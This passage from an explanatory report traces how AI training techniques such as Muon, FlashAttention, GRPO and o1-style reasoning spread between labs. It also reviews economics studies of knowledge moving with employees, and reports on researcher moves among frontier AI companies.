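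K2 has a trillion weights. In a model that large, Muon can make attention scores (measures of how well a query matches a key) grow until training becomes unstable. QK-norm, the rescaling that Qwen3 uses, usually prevents this. But K2 uses multi-head latent attention, which for efficiency never writes out the full queries and keys when the model runs, so QK-norm has nothing to rescale. Moonshot instead checks the largest score $s$ after each step. If $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$, the program multiplies the query weights by $\eta^{\alpha}$ and the key weights by $\eta^{1-\alpha}$, where $\eta=t/s$, as Kimi's announcement of the model explains. With a threshold of 100, a score of 400 and $\alpha=0.5$, it halves both sets of weights, which cuts the score to 100. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

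Zhipu and DeepSeek solved the same problem differently. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's researchers orthogonalize each attention head's part of the matrix separately, and the scores stay stable without a limit. DeepSeek's new attention design allows it to rescale queries and keys directly. Su had already raised the possibility of treating heads separately in his late-2025 guide, and *Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on Moonshot's model of that name, lists "Per-Head Muon" among the model's features. Moonshot may have got the method from Zhipu or developed its own idea.

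The technique's spread can be traced through its numbers. The coefficients 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315 came from Jordan's ad hoc search, so another lab would be very unlikely to find the same ones independently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives them for the first eight of its ten iterations. For the last two it uses 2, −1.5 and 0.5, a slower set also found in Jordan's write-up. Those two iterations would take a singular value of 0.71 to 0.97 and then 1.00. *GLM-4.5* (2025) gives Moonshot's update size of 0.2, and *MeqMuon* (2026) lists 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, more than 18 months after the thread (DeepSeek, 2026).

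Only the first step in Muon's spread, from Jordan to Moonshot, happened without a formal paper, and even then Jordan's write-up contained most of what a paper would. Zhipu and DeepSeek had Moonshot's paper, code and Moonlight model. DeepSeek had also seen Muon work in a trillion-parameter model.

### Why the libraries took longer

Developers had built the training libraries around optimizers such as Adam, which updates each weight using only that weight's own gradients. A program can therefore join all the gradients into one long list and cut it into equal pieces, one for each GPU, as DeepSpeed did for ZeRO. By the time the optimizer ran, the gradients had lost the matrix shape that Muon needs to orthogonalize them. In a PyTorch blog post, DeepSpeed's developers describe how they moved Muon's calculation to before the gradients are joined into a list and marked which weights it should handle.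 They published this work in May 2026, 19 months after Jordan's thread, though some of the code may have been available earlier.

Moonshot had an easier start because it apparently used an older version of Megatron-LM. As toothacher17 explains, that version laid the matrices end to end before dividing them, so most of them stayed whole on one GPU. Only matrices split between GPUs needed special handling, which took about ten lines of code. A newer version of Megatron-LM and PyTorch's sharding software cut every matrix into slices, so the GPUs would have to exchange data for each one. In toothacher17's view, this is why many researchers outside China thought that Muon could not scale, though they and Moonshot could each have been right about their own software.

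Nvidia later added an optimizer that assigns whole layers to each GPU to Megatron Core. Running Kimi K2 on 256 of its GB300 chips, Nvidia measured 1,029 trillion useful operations per second per GPU with Muon and 1,051 trillion with AdamW, which makes Muon about 2% slower.

By late 2025, Muon was also part of PyTorch and Keras, another general library for neural networks. But Su counted at least four versions, which differ in how they scale the updates. PyTorch included Jordan's version, as the default, and Moonshot's. It later added a third by Jeremy Bernstein, one of Muon's co-developers. Someone who switches from AdamW to Jordan's version without changing the step size gets updates roughly ten times too small for common matrix sizes. Su believes that some of the bad reviews of Muon come from this mistake.

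The version in Keras was wrong when Su wrote his guide. Jordan's scaling depends on the number of inputs and outputs of a layer. PyTorch stores the outputs along the first dimension of the matrix and Keras along the second, but Keras's developers had copied PyTorch's formula unchanged. Exact copying is usually an advantage of code, but here the copied formula assumed a matrix layout that Keras does not use.

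### How much does Muon help?

Moonshot's twofold gain has not held up well in independent tests. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten newer optimizers, tuning each one separately. In models with 0.1 billion weights, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the best optimizers, including Muon, to reach the same error. At 1.2 billion weights, it needed only about 1.1 times as many. Many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. In one popular recipe, correcting the step size alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

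Wen and colleagues measured gains mainly in tokens rather than time, so a 1.1-fold gain would disappear if Muon made each step 10% slower. Nvidia's figures suggest that good code keeps the slowdown much smaller. Moonshot had also tested only fairly short training runs relative to the size of its models. When Wen and colleagues trained on eight times as much data relative to model size, two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook Muon. But K2 has more than 800 times as many weights as the largest model in their tests, so the trend may not continue that far. In a guide to Muon, Su tells users to expect it to be only slightly better than Adam in most cases.

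The evidence that Muon helps in post-training is mixed. When DeepSpeed's developers fine-tuned Moonlight, Muon beat AdamW on three of four tests by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points and lost the fourth by 1.5. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that Muon helped in training models to carry out tasks, but that the benefit disappeared when its updates were scaled to the typical size of AdamW's, as they are in Moonshot's version. Labs adopted Muon for their largest training runs while researchers still disagreed about how much it helped.

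### The papers that came before Muon

David Carlson and colleagues had described most of the idea nine years earlier, in a 2015 paper on stochastic spectral descent, which also orthogonalizes gradients. They used it without momentum, for restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of neural network. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalized gradients and added momentum afterwards, but a well-tuned standard optimizer still did better in their best experiments. Jordan added Carlson's work to the write-up only in July 2025, and Su also found it after writing his first post.

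The limits of publication only partly explain why these papers failed to spread the idea to language models. Carlson and Tuddenham both used slower ways to orthogonalize, and Jordan found that the best results required applying momentum before orthogonalizing. Most importantly, neither paper reported faster language-model training. Jordan describes the field as a "graveyard of dead optimizers" whose inventors had claimed to beat AdamW, so another paper with good results would have given a busy lab little reason to try its optimizer.

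In March 2021, Su described rotary position embeddings, a way to represent word order in a transformer, on his Chinese-language blog. The technique groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the word's position. If the angle is 10 degrees per word, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40. Their positions affect how well they match only through the difference, 30 degrees, which is the same for any two words three places apart. Real models use a different angle for each pair of numbers.

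The formal paper appeared in April 2021. That same month, EleutherAI published an explanation in English and its own tests, and in June it used the technique in its GPT-J model. Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA later adopted it too, and DeepSeek-V4 still applies it to 64 numbers in each query. A blog post can evidently start a technique spreading to nearly every lab, as long as someone who can test it reads the post. Su later did that for Muon, and he is listed second on Moonshot's paper on scaling it.

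### FlashAttention: a paper and code together

Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention and its code in May 2022. For a text of 8,192 tokens, ordinary attention calculates about 67 million scores per head, writes them to the GPU's main memory and reads them back several times. The chip spends much of its time waiting for this data.

FlashAttention avoids storing the full table of scores. If $s_j$ is the current word's score for word $j$ and $v_j$ is that word's value, attention produces

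$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A program can build up both sums gradually. It loads a small block, or tile, of keys and values into the fast memory on the chip, adds their terms to the two sums, discards the scores and loads the next tile. Suppose the first tile contributes 6 to the upper sum and 2 to the lower one, and the second contributes 4 and 3. The result is 10 divided by 5, the same as if the program had processed both tiles at once. Exponentials can become too large for the chip to represent, so the program subtracts the largest score so far from each score and corrects the sums when it finds a larger one. During training, it recalculates the scores when it needs gradients, which is faster than fetching them from slower memory.

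Parts of this were already known. Nvidia researchers described the running sum in 2018, and in December 2021 the Google researchers Markus Rabe and Charles Staats showed how to use it to save memory in attention. Dao and colleagues focused on the movement of data between the two kinds of memory and wrote code that controlled it directly. They reported training GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with Hugging Face's code and 1.7 times as fast as with Megatron-LM. They acknowledged that writing such code took considerable engineering effort. Because they released theirs, others could use the technique without repeating that work.

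Meta's February 2023 paper on LLaMA documents how part of FlashAttention reached a large model through Meta's open-source library xFormers. Meta used an attention program from the library that drew on Rabe and Staats's method and took its gradient calculation from FlashAttention. PyTorch 2.0 included FlashAttention in March 2023, ten months after its paper. The Transformers library added direct support for FlashAttention's second version that autumn, and many users now run FlashAttention without choosing it.

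FlashAttention has needed new code as chips changed. When Dao and colleagues released the third version for Nvidia's H100 in July 2024, they reported that it reached up to 75% of the chip's theoretical speed, compared with only 35% for the second version. The mathematics had barely changed, so someone who knew the idea but had only the older code would have got about half the speed that the new code could reach.

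### GRPO: a paper without training code

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization in its DeepSeekMath paper in February 2024. PPO normally trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO saves that memory by comparing several answers to the same question instead. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

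where $r_i$ is its reward and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three answers had been right, each would have got 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

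DeepSeek didn't release its training code for GRPO, but the formula is short and PPO code was widely available. Alibaba's Qwen team was using GRPO for its Qwen2.5-Math models by September 2024, so the paper was evidently enough for a lab with experienced staff.

GRPO became much more widely used after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with it, on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face added a GRPO trainer to TRL in version 0.14 about ten days later. The two events were too close together to separate their effects by the timing of later adoption, but their order suggests that R1 created most of the demand. Few developers outside DeepSeek and Qwen seem to have used GRPO in the 11 months before R1, and code alone would not have given them a reason to choose it over PPO. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab, switched its Tülu model from PPO to GRPO in February 2025 using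 its own training software instead of TRL's trainer.

The TRL library probably made it practical for smaller teams to try R1's method. The example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation takes about ten lines of code and trains a model with half a billion weights in roughly a day on eight GPUs. TRL's current version of GRPO also includes corrections that several other groups have made since 2024, so users don't have to find them separately. DeepSeek's original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. TRL no longer does this by default. It also leaves out the original penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because several later studies found it unnecessary.

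TRL spreads many other techniques in the same way. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports more than 75 post-training methods and 3 million downloads a month. TRL's developers put new methods in an experimental part of the library, where the code can change without warning, and move a method to the stable part if enough people use it and it is easy to maintain. Unsloth and Axolotl, two other training tools with thousands of users between them, build on TRL, so a new default in TRL can reach people who never chose to install it.

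Downloads are a poor guide to a library's influence on large models, though. Hugging Face reports only about 100,000 downloads a month for verl, another reinforcement-learning library, but notes that developers have tested it with a model of 671 billion weights. TRL can train models with more than 70 billion weights on several machines, but it lacks built-in tensor parallelism. TRL probably does more to spread techniques among researchers and smaller companies than among the labs with the largest models. DeepSeek has kept using GRPO, and Nvidia's description of DeepSeek-V4 lists it as part of the post-training, more than two years after the first paper.

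### o1: neither a paper on the method nor code

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes a long chain of thought before answering, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data. It also hid most of the chain of thought from users, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage.

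DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1 preview. The Qwen team followed eight days later, and Google in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. That was just over four months after the o1 preview and less than seven weeks after the full version.

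Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek explained how it had done this. It gave a pretrained model problems with answers that a program could check, rewarded correct answers and the right format, and trained the model with GRPO. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, this training alone raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also reported that neither training another model to judge each step of the reasoning nor searching through a tree of possible next steps had worked well. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or both of these methods. Competitors had learned from OpenAI's announcement that the goal was reachable, but some of them still lost time on the wrong methods.

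Of the four cases, this one shows the demonstration effect most clearly. A demonstration can raise a manager's estimate of the odds that an investment will succeed. If a project costs $10 million, is worth $50 million if it succeeds, and has a 10% chance of success, its expected return is $5 million and a sensible manager turns it down. If a competitor's product raises the estimate to 60%, the expected return is $30 million, even though the manager's researchers know nothing new about the method. A demonstration can also keep a team going after early failures, as the Moscow measurements did for the physicists in Glasgow. Muon's speedrun record and R1's test scores probably helped those techniques in the same way.

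It is uncertain how much of the speed came from the demonstration. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1, so it already had a suitable algorithm and experience with mathematical reasoning. Google also had its own research on reasoning. If these teams started before September 2024, they took longer than a count from OpenAI's announcement suggests. Other channels may also have helped. The press had been reporting on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023, and OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models. R1 reproduced o1's ability, but a similar score doesn't prove that two labs used the same method, and OpenAI has never published enough to show how closely R1 reproduced the technique.

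### What four cases can show

| Technique | First public form | Early use by another lab | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Thread and code, October 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 | Under 5 months |
| FlashAttention | Paper and code, May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 months |
| GRPO | Paper, February 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |
| o1's reasoning training | Product announcement, September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview, November 2024 | 10 weeks |

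A lab can adopt a technique without a formal paper, as Moonshot did, or without official training code, as Qwen did. Competitors reproduced an important ability of o1 without either.

The times in the last column are much weaker evidence of which channel is fastest. Reasoning models have the shortest lag and the least published detail, but secrecy did not speed their spread. They were commercially urgent, and several labs were well prepared to build them. The dates also measure different things, since Moonlight and LLaMA required new pretraining runs while DeepSeek could start from a model it already had. Some labs may have used each technique earlier without publishing anything about it.

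All four techniques also became famous, so their histories are easy to trace. To find out how often a paper or code release fails to spread a technique, someone would have to list every method released in a given period and track whether anyone used it. Such a list would have counted the orthogonalization papers of 2015 and 2022 as failures, and they are in this account only because Muon later succeeded.

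## What have economists found about knowledge that moves with employees?

Unlike a code release, an engineer's job change usually leaves no public record of what the new employer learned. Economists have mostly studied such moves through patents, because a patent lists its inventors, the company that owns it and the earlier patents it builds on. An inventor who appears on one company's patents and later on another's has probably changed jobs. If the second company then begins to cite the inventor's earlier patents, some knowledge has probably moved as well.

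### Engineers who moved to Korea and Taiwan

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, used this method to study how South Korea and Taiwan caught up in semiconductors. They traced 28 engineers who had patented for American companies and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. The engineers' 82 later patents contained 572 citations. For each cited patent, they picked a control, a patent of the same type and about the same date that the engineer had not cited. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's former employer significantly more often than the controls did.

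Such engineers seem to have helped Samsung learn to make advanced memory chips quickly. When Samsung entered that market in 1983, it licensed designs from the American company Micron, which was reluctant to reveal important know-how. Samsung set up a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired Korean engineers who had worked at companies such as IBM and Intel. (Korean chip companies paid some of these recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives.) The laboratory mastered the first licensed design within six months, although competitors had predicted that Samsung could not produce such a chip within three years. Ten months later, it had its own design for the next generation, reportedly better than Micron's.

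The recruits were only partly responsible for Samsung's progress. The company also spent heavily on its own research, and chip equipment makers gave it full technical support because it was the first to buy their new machines.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, also found that knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring company depended less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from the company's, and when the engineer worked outside the company's main areas. This suggests that a company learns more from hiring someone who knows an unfamiliar field than from hiring another specialist in its own.

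However, the citations in the study of Korea and Taiwan all came from the engineers' own patents. The citations show that the engineers kept using what they knew, but not whether their new colleagues learned it.

### Learning or good hiring?

A company may do better after hiring someone even if it learned nothing from that person. Companies try to hire good people, and good people have ideas that others would have used anyway. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, confirms that the quality of inventors' work affects which ones other companies hire away. A company may also hire an expert because it has already decided to enter the expert's field. In both cases, it would have cited the expert's patents more than average even without the move.

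Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, dealt with this by looking at the years before the move as well. They took 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later changed employers. They paired each one with a patent of the same type and year whose inventor stayed put, and counted how often the hiring company cited the two. These are the average numbers of citations per patent per year:

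| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |
| Difference | 0.0089 | 0.0335 |

The difference between the recruits' patents and the comparison patents was 0.0335 after the move, but 0.0089 of that, more than a quarter, already existed when the inventor still worked elsewhere. Crediting hiring with the whole difference would therefore overstate its effect. Subtracting the earlier difference leaves 0.0246. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any advantage that the recruits' patents had all along, and the comparison patents account for a general rise in the company's interest in the field.

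In Singh and Agrawal's preferred estimate, which gives every patent its own baseline, hiring an inventor increased the company's use of that inventor's earlier patents by 202%, roughly tripling it. The version they published in 2011 gives an increase of 219%. Citations were still rare after the hire, with the company citing a typical recruit's patent once every 25 years, up from once every 71.

Most of these patents were probably public by the time their inventors moved, so the hiring company could have read them without hiring anyone. But it used them far more after the inventor arrived. This is some of the best evidence that companies miss many of the uses of an idea when they have only a written description of it.

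If a company turned to one narrow topic in the same year that it hired an expert on it, the comparison patents might not capture the change. Singh and Agrawal therefore prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas, not that it causes it. They repeated the analysis with 2,543 more closely matched pairs of patents, including in how often the hiring company had cited them before the move. The increase was almost the same, and they found no sign of a rise in the years just before the move.

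### Who uses the recruit's ideas?

In the more closely matched sample, recruits citing their own old patents in new ones accounted for 46% of the increase. People who had already shared a patent with the recruit accounted for another 22%, and everyone else at the company for the remaining 32%.

Recruits' share of the company's citations of their earlier patents hardly shrank, even though colleagues had time to learn. Eight years after the move, recruits still made more than a third of those citations.

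Some of this may be an effect of patent law, because American applicants must list the relevant earlier patents they know about, and inventors know their own. Colleagues may also absorb a recruit's habits and judgement without ever citing a patent, which the study would not measure.

When a recruit applies a technique from a previous job at a new company, the technique reaches a second team, but that team may lose it if the recruit leaves. Singh and Agrawal point out that this gives the recruit bargaining power, so much of the value may end up in the recruit's pay. A library doesn't have this weakness, because people can use a technique in it without any contact with the person who developed it, as they could with Tri Dao's FlashAttention once it was in PyTorch.

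Other studies have looked at people who did not move. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, found that knowledge in the semiconductor industry also flows back to the company that lost the employee. Good hiring can't explain this, since that company lost an employee rather than gaining one. The knowledge probably travels through friendships between former colleagues, although two companies with increasingly similar work might both exchange staff and cite each other more. Sharoni (2023) found that when an inventor relocates, the collaborators left behind go on to produce more patents, and more highly cited ones, than similar inventors. These findings suggest that a move also creates a link between two places, which can carry knowledge in either direction.

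### Michigan's accidental experiment

A change in the law can affect how many employees change jobs without affecting how skilled they are. A non-compete agreement forbids an employee to join a competitor for some time after leaving. Michigan had banned the enforcement of these agreements since 1905. In 1985 a state antitrust law repealed the ban, apparently by accident, and employers could then enforce them.

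Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patents to track inventors before and after Michigan began enforcing non-competes. They compared Michigan with states that did not enforce them, and allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Relative to inventors in the other states, those in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers. The effect was larger for inventors whose skills were specific to their company and for specialists in narrow technical fields. These inventors may have the most tacit knowledge.

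Nobody seems to have changed the law because of who was leaving, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of movers with stayers. But Marx and colleagues measured moves, not knowledge. If recruits carry techniques, fewer moves should mean slower diffusion, though the study can't show how much slower. Singh and Agrawal also mention an opposite effect: companies that worry less about losing staff may invest more in research and training, and would then have more knowledge to pass on.

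### R&D managers preferred publications

The best evidence against hiring as a main channel comes from a survey. In 1994 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked the managers of more than a thousand American industrial R&D laboratories how research at universities and government institutes had reached them. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002) reported the share who considered each channel at least moderately important to a recent major project:

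| Channel | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Publications and reports | 41% |
| Informal exchange | 36% |
| Public meetings and conferences | 35% |
| Consulting | 32% |
| Recently hired graduates | 20% |
| Temporary exchanges of staff | 6% |

Publications ranked first, with twice the share that recent graduates had. Because the managers reported what they had used, the survey also covers knowledge that never led to a patent citation. The survey is old, but it is fairly direct evidence on AI techniques that start at universities, such as FlashAttention and PagedAttention.

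It is much weaker evidence about companies copying each other. Academics have good reason to publish, and a professor will usually answer a company's question. OpenAI published no paper on how it trained o1, and its staff may not discuss its training methods with competitors. Recent graduates are also a poor proxy for an engineer who has spent three years on a competitor's training runs. Much of what graduates learned at university is already in print, while the engineer may know things the competitor has never published.

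Informal exchange and consulting both ranked far above hiring in the survey, and both involve people talking to each other, so the survey doesn't show that papers matter more than people in general. Collins's laser builders also learned more from visits and calls than from people who changed workplaces.

### AI workers and company performance

Two recent studies use online career profiles instead of patents. This is useful in AI, where many techniques never become patents.

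Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, searched more than 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related keywords in job titles and descriptions. They found about 1.2 million AI workers and traced their moves to 2,189 listed companies from almost 16,000 employers. For each hiring company, they calculated

$$\text{AI pool}=\sum_i p_i a_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of its AI recruits who came from employer $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of that employer's workforce in AI jobs. Suppose a company hires three AI workers from a bank where 2% of staff work on AI and one from a technology firm where 10% do. Its AI pool is $0.75\times2\%+0.25\times10\%=4\%$.

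Companies with a larger pool sold more, after accounting for their own capital, materials, AI staff and other staff. The effect was small, and doubling the pool was associated with roughly 0.35% higher sales. But AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce, and Wang and colleagues estimated that the effect, relative to their number, was two to three times that of hiring other IT staff.

It is hard to know how much of this effect comes from learning. Wang and colleagues compared companies within the same industry but did not control for permanent differences between them, so a well-run company might both sell more and attract people from the best AI employers. To address this, they used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which should affect where recruits come from but not how well the hiring company is run. The effect kept its sign, but they weighted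 the states by where each company's recruits had come from, so the measure still partly depends on the company's own choices.

They also found that the gains came mainly from recruits whose former employers had a flat hierarchy or developed products through rapid experiments. They measured flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of seniority levels, and they distinguished at most 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees will therefore nearly always count as flatter than one with 100, so the flatness result may largely reflect the former employer's size.

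In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million records to map workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They classified each move by the job the worker left, so a machine-learning engineer becoming a manager elsewhere counted as an AI move, but a programmer taking a first AI job did not.

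Economists scored companies with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank websites, which gives a company a high score if it hires people from other high-scoring companies. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a company value (shares plus debt, minus cash) about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for the size of the company's AI workforce. The link with operating earnings was weaker and could be due to chance.

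Hiring also became more concentrated. The top tenth of companies received 56% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the companies at the top changed fairly often. In the United States, about 27% of the most central companies in AI hiring lost that position each year, compared with under 10% in hiring for other staff.

Neither study can show that a technique moved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that financial results don't directly measure knowledge transfer, and an increase in value could mean that promising companies attract both investors and staff. Sales are an equally indirect measure. A retailer's sales may rise after it hires someone who installs a standard recommendation system, even though the technique has been public for years. When a lab hires someone who knows how to stabilise a huge training run, any effect on sales may take years to appear.

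Most of the people in these studies also do very different work from researchers at frontier labs. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American companies in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout both periods, so neither study could include them as hiring companies.

### When academics join large companies

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows about 150,000 researchers who had published at computer science conferences, a group closer to the people who invent techniques. Among those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 5% worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM three years later, compared with 11% of those who finished in 2020. Over the same period, the share in tenure-track university jobs fell from 26% to 15%.

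Researchers with AI papers were especially likely to join these firms, but they may have been more interested in joining them anyway. To measure the effect of having a paper accepted, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, they compared those whose papers were accepted with those who were rejected but had similar reviews, careers and backgrounds. Acceptance was partly luck for papers with middling reviews.

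Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. The matching was imperfect because accepted papers still had slightly better reviews on average, but several methods gave fairly similar estimates.

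A paper therefore makes a technique public and, to some extent, helps companies find people who understand it well enough to be worth hiring. A company that reads about a method but can't get it to work can try to hire the paper's author.

Miserocchi and colleagues also compared researchers who moved to top firms with researchers who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the publication output of those who moved to firms had fallen by about 57% relative to the tenure-track group. The relative decline was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. They estimate that the public misses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result.

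If a researcher who would have written ten AI papers as a professor joins a company, the company gets their skills, unpublished know-how and memory of what failed, while other teams get five or six papers instead of ten. The earlier papers stay public, so the loss mainly affects techniques the researcher develops after the move. Those techniques can still spread through released code or another job change, but they reach fewer teams than they would if published.

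The count of missing papers may be too high. Professors soon start co-authoring their students' papers, so supervision may explain part of the gap. Some researchers may also have published more than usual just before moving, hoping for a job offer, and would have slowed down anyway. The papers that movers did publish in AI became more likely to be among the most cited 10%, so the number of papers lost probably overstates the loss of useful techniques.

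The estimate may be too low for today's frontier labs, though. The comparison requires five years of data after each move, and the data end in 2023, so it covers no move later than 2018. Google had published the transformer only the year before, and large companies were still fairly open about their best methods. A researcher who joins a lab that keeps its training methods secret probably stops publishing on them.

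## Have techniques moved with researchers between frontier labs?

The economists' data largely leave out the companies that train the most capable models. Zeki Data, a British data company, has studied them using public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026) reports the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Of the people who left in the 12 months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

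However, DeepMind is still growing, so its number of specialists in language and multimodal models (which also handle images or sound) probably rose even though their share of its staff fell. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, which Nolan describes as a net loss. But if two people joined for each one who left, about 31 of these specialists arrived for every 19 who left.

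Public profiles give only a rough picture of how techniques move with researchers. Zeki may miss people who have no profile, and a job title is weak evidence of what someone knows. Denny Zhou, who developed chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its intermediate steps), left DeepMind for Meta in early 2026. The move was visible only as a changed title on LinkedIn, according to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind has lost six researchers to Meta, OpenAI, and Anthropic* (2026). The website Keenable automatically compiled three lists of named moves over roughly the same period, and their totals differ partly because they cover different labs. The lists contain 27 moves (*Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*), 41 (*Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*) and 43 (*Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind*).

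These are some of the best-known moves:

| Reported | Who | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | OpenAI | Meta |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer, co-inventor of the transformer | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Lilian Weng, co-founder of Thinking Machines | Thinking Machines | OpenAI |
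| August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Google DeepMind | Discovery Loop, their own start-up |

Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai made up OpenAI's whole Zurich office, and they had joined from DeepMind only about half a year before leaving for Meta. In principle, they could have brought DeepMind's methods to OpenAI and both labs' methods to Meta. Jumper will take longer to bring what he knows to his new employer. newscontroller (2026), reposting a Business Insider article, mentions a year of garden leave, during which an employee who has resigned may not start the new job.

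By early 2025, Thinking Machines had hired about 20 of OpenAI's staff. Weng was its fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, and Keenable counts four people who went back to OpenAI. Those four could have brought back what they learned at Thinking Machines.

### Teams that left together

A researcher who changes labs alone may find that nobody at the new employer can use what they know. The spread of techniques is easier to study when a team founds a company, because the company starts with only what its first employees bring and what is already public.

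Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). They had been central to the work on GPT-3. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's research, Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws. In December 2021, Anthropic published experiments with a language model of 52 billion weights. Stanford researchers compared 30 models in November 2022, and a later version of Anthropic's model, also trained with human feedback, was among the three most accurate, ahead of the original GPT-3 with its 175 billion weights.

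Much of what Anthropic's founders needed was public by then, in OpenAI's papers and in Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. The Israeli company AI21 used both libraries to build a model slightly larger than GPT-3, which it announced in August 2021. Its developers had not worked on GPT-3, so the founders' techniques were available to others. But AI21 was already nearly four years old, while Anthropic had to hire a team and set up its systems from scratch. The founders' experience may have saved Anthropic several months, but there is no way to measure this.

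Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. Mensch had worked at DeepMind on Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how much data a model of a given size needs, and Lample and Lacroix had helped create LLaMA at Meta. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in late September, five months after its founding. In the company's tests, it beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which has nearly twice as many weights, on every benchmark.

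The Mistral 7B paper lists 18 authors, four of whom had also been among LLaMA's 14. Three others had worked on BLOOM at Hugging Face. Little of the model's design was secret. It used grouped-query attention, which Google had published in May 2023, and sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each layer can attend (here 4,096 tokens). Researchers had described versions of sliding-window attention in 2019 and 2020. The paper thanks Tri Dao and Daniel Haziza, a developer of Meta's xFormers library, for quickly adding Mistral's changes to FlashAttention and xFormers.

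A lab could match LLaMA without anyone from Meta. In May 2023, less than three months after the LLaMA paper, the start-up MosaicML released MPT-7B and reported that it was about as good as the LLaMA model of the same size. Mistral later did much better at that size. It said almost nothing about its training data, so the advantage may have come from the founders' skill in choosing and cleaning text. That would fit people who had just done this work at Meta, but outsiders can't check it.

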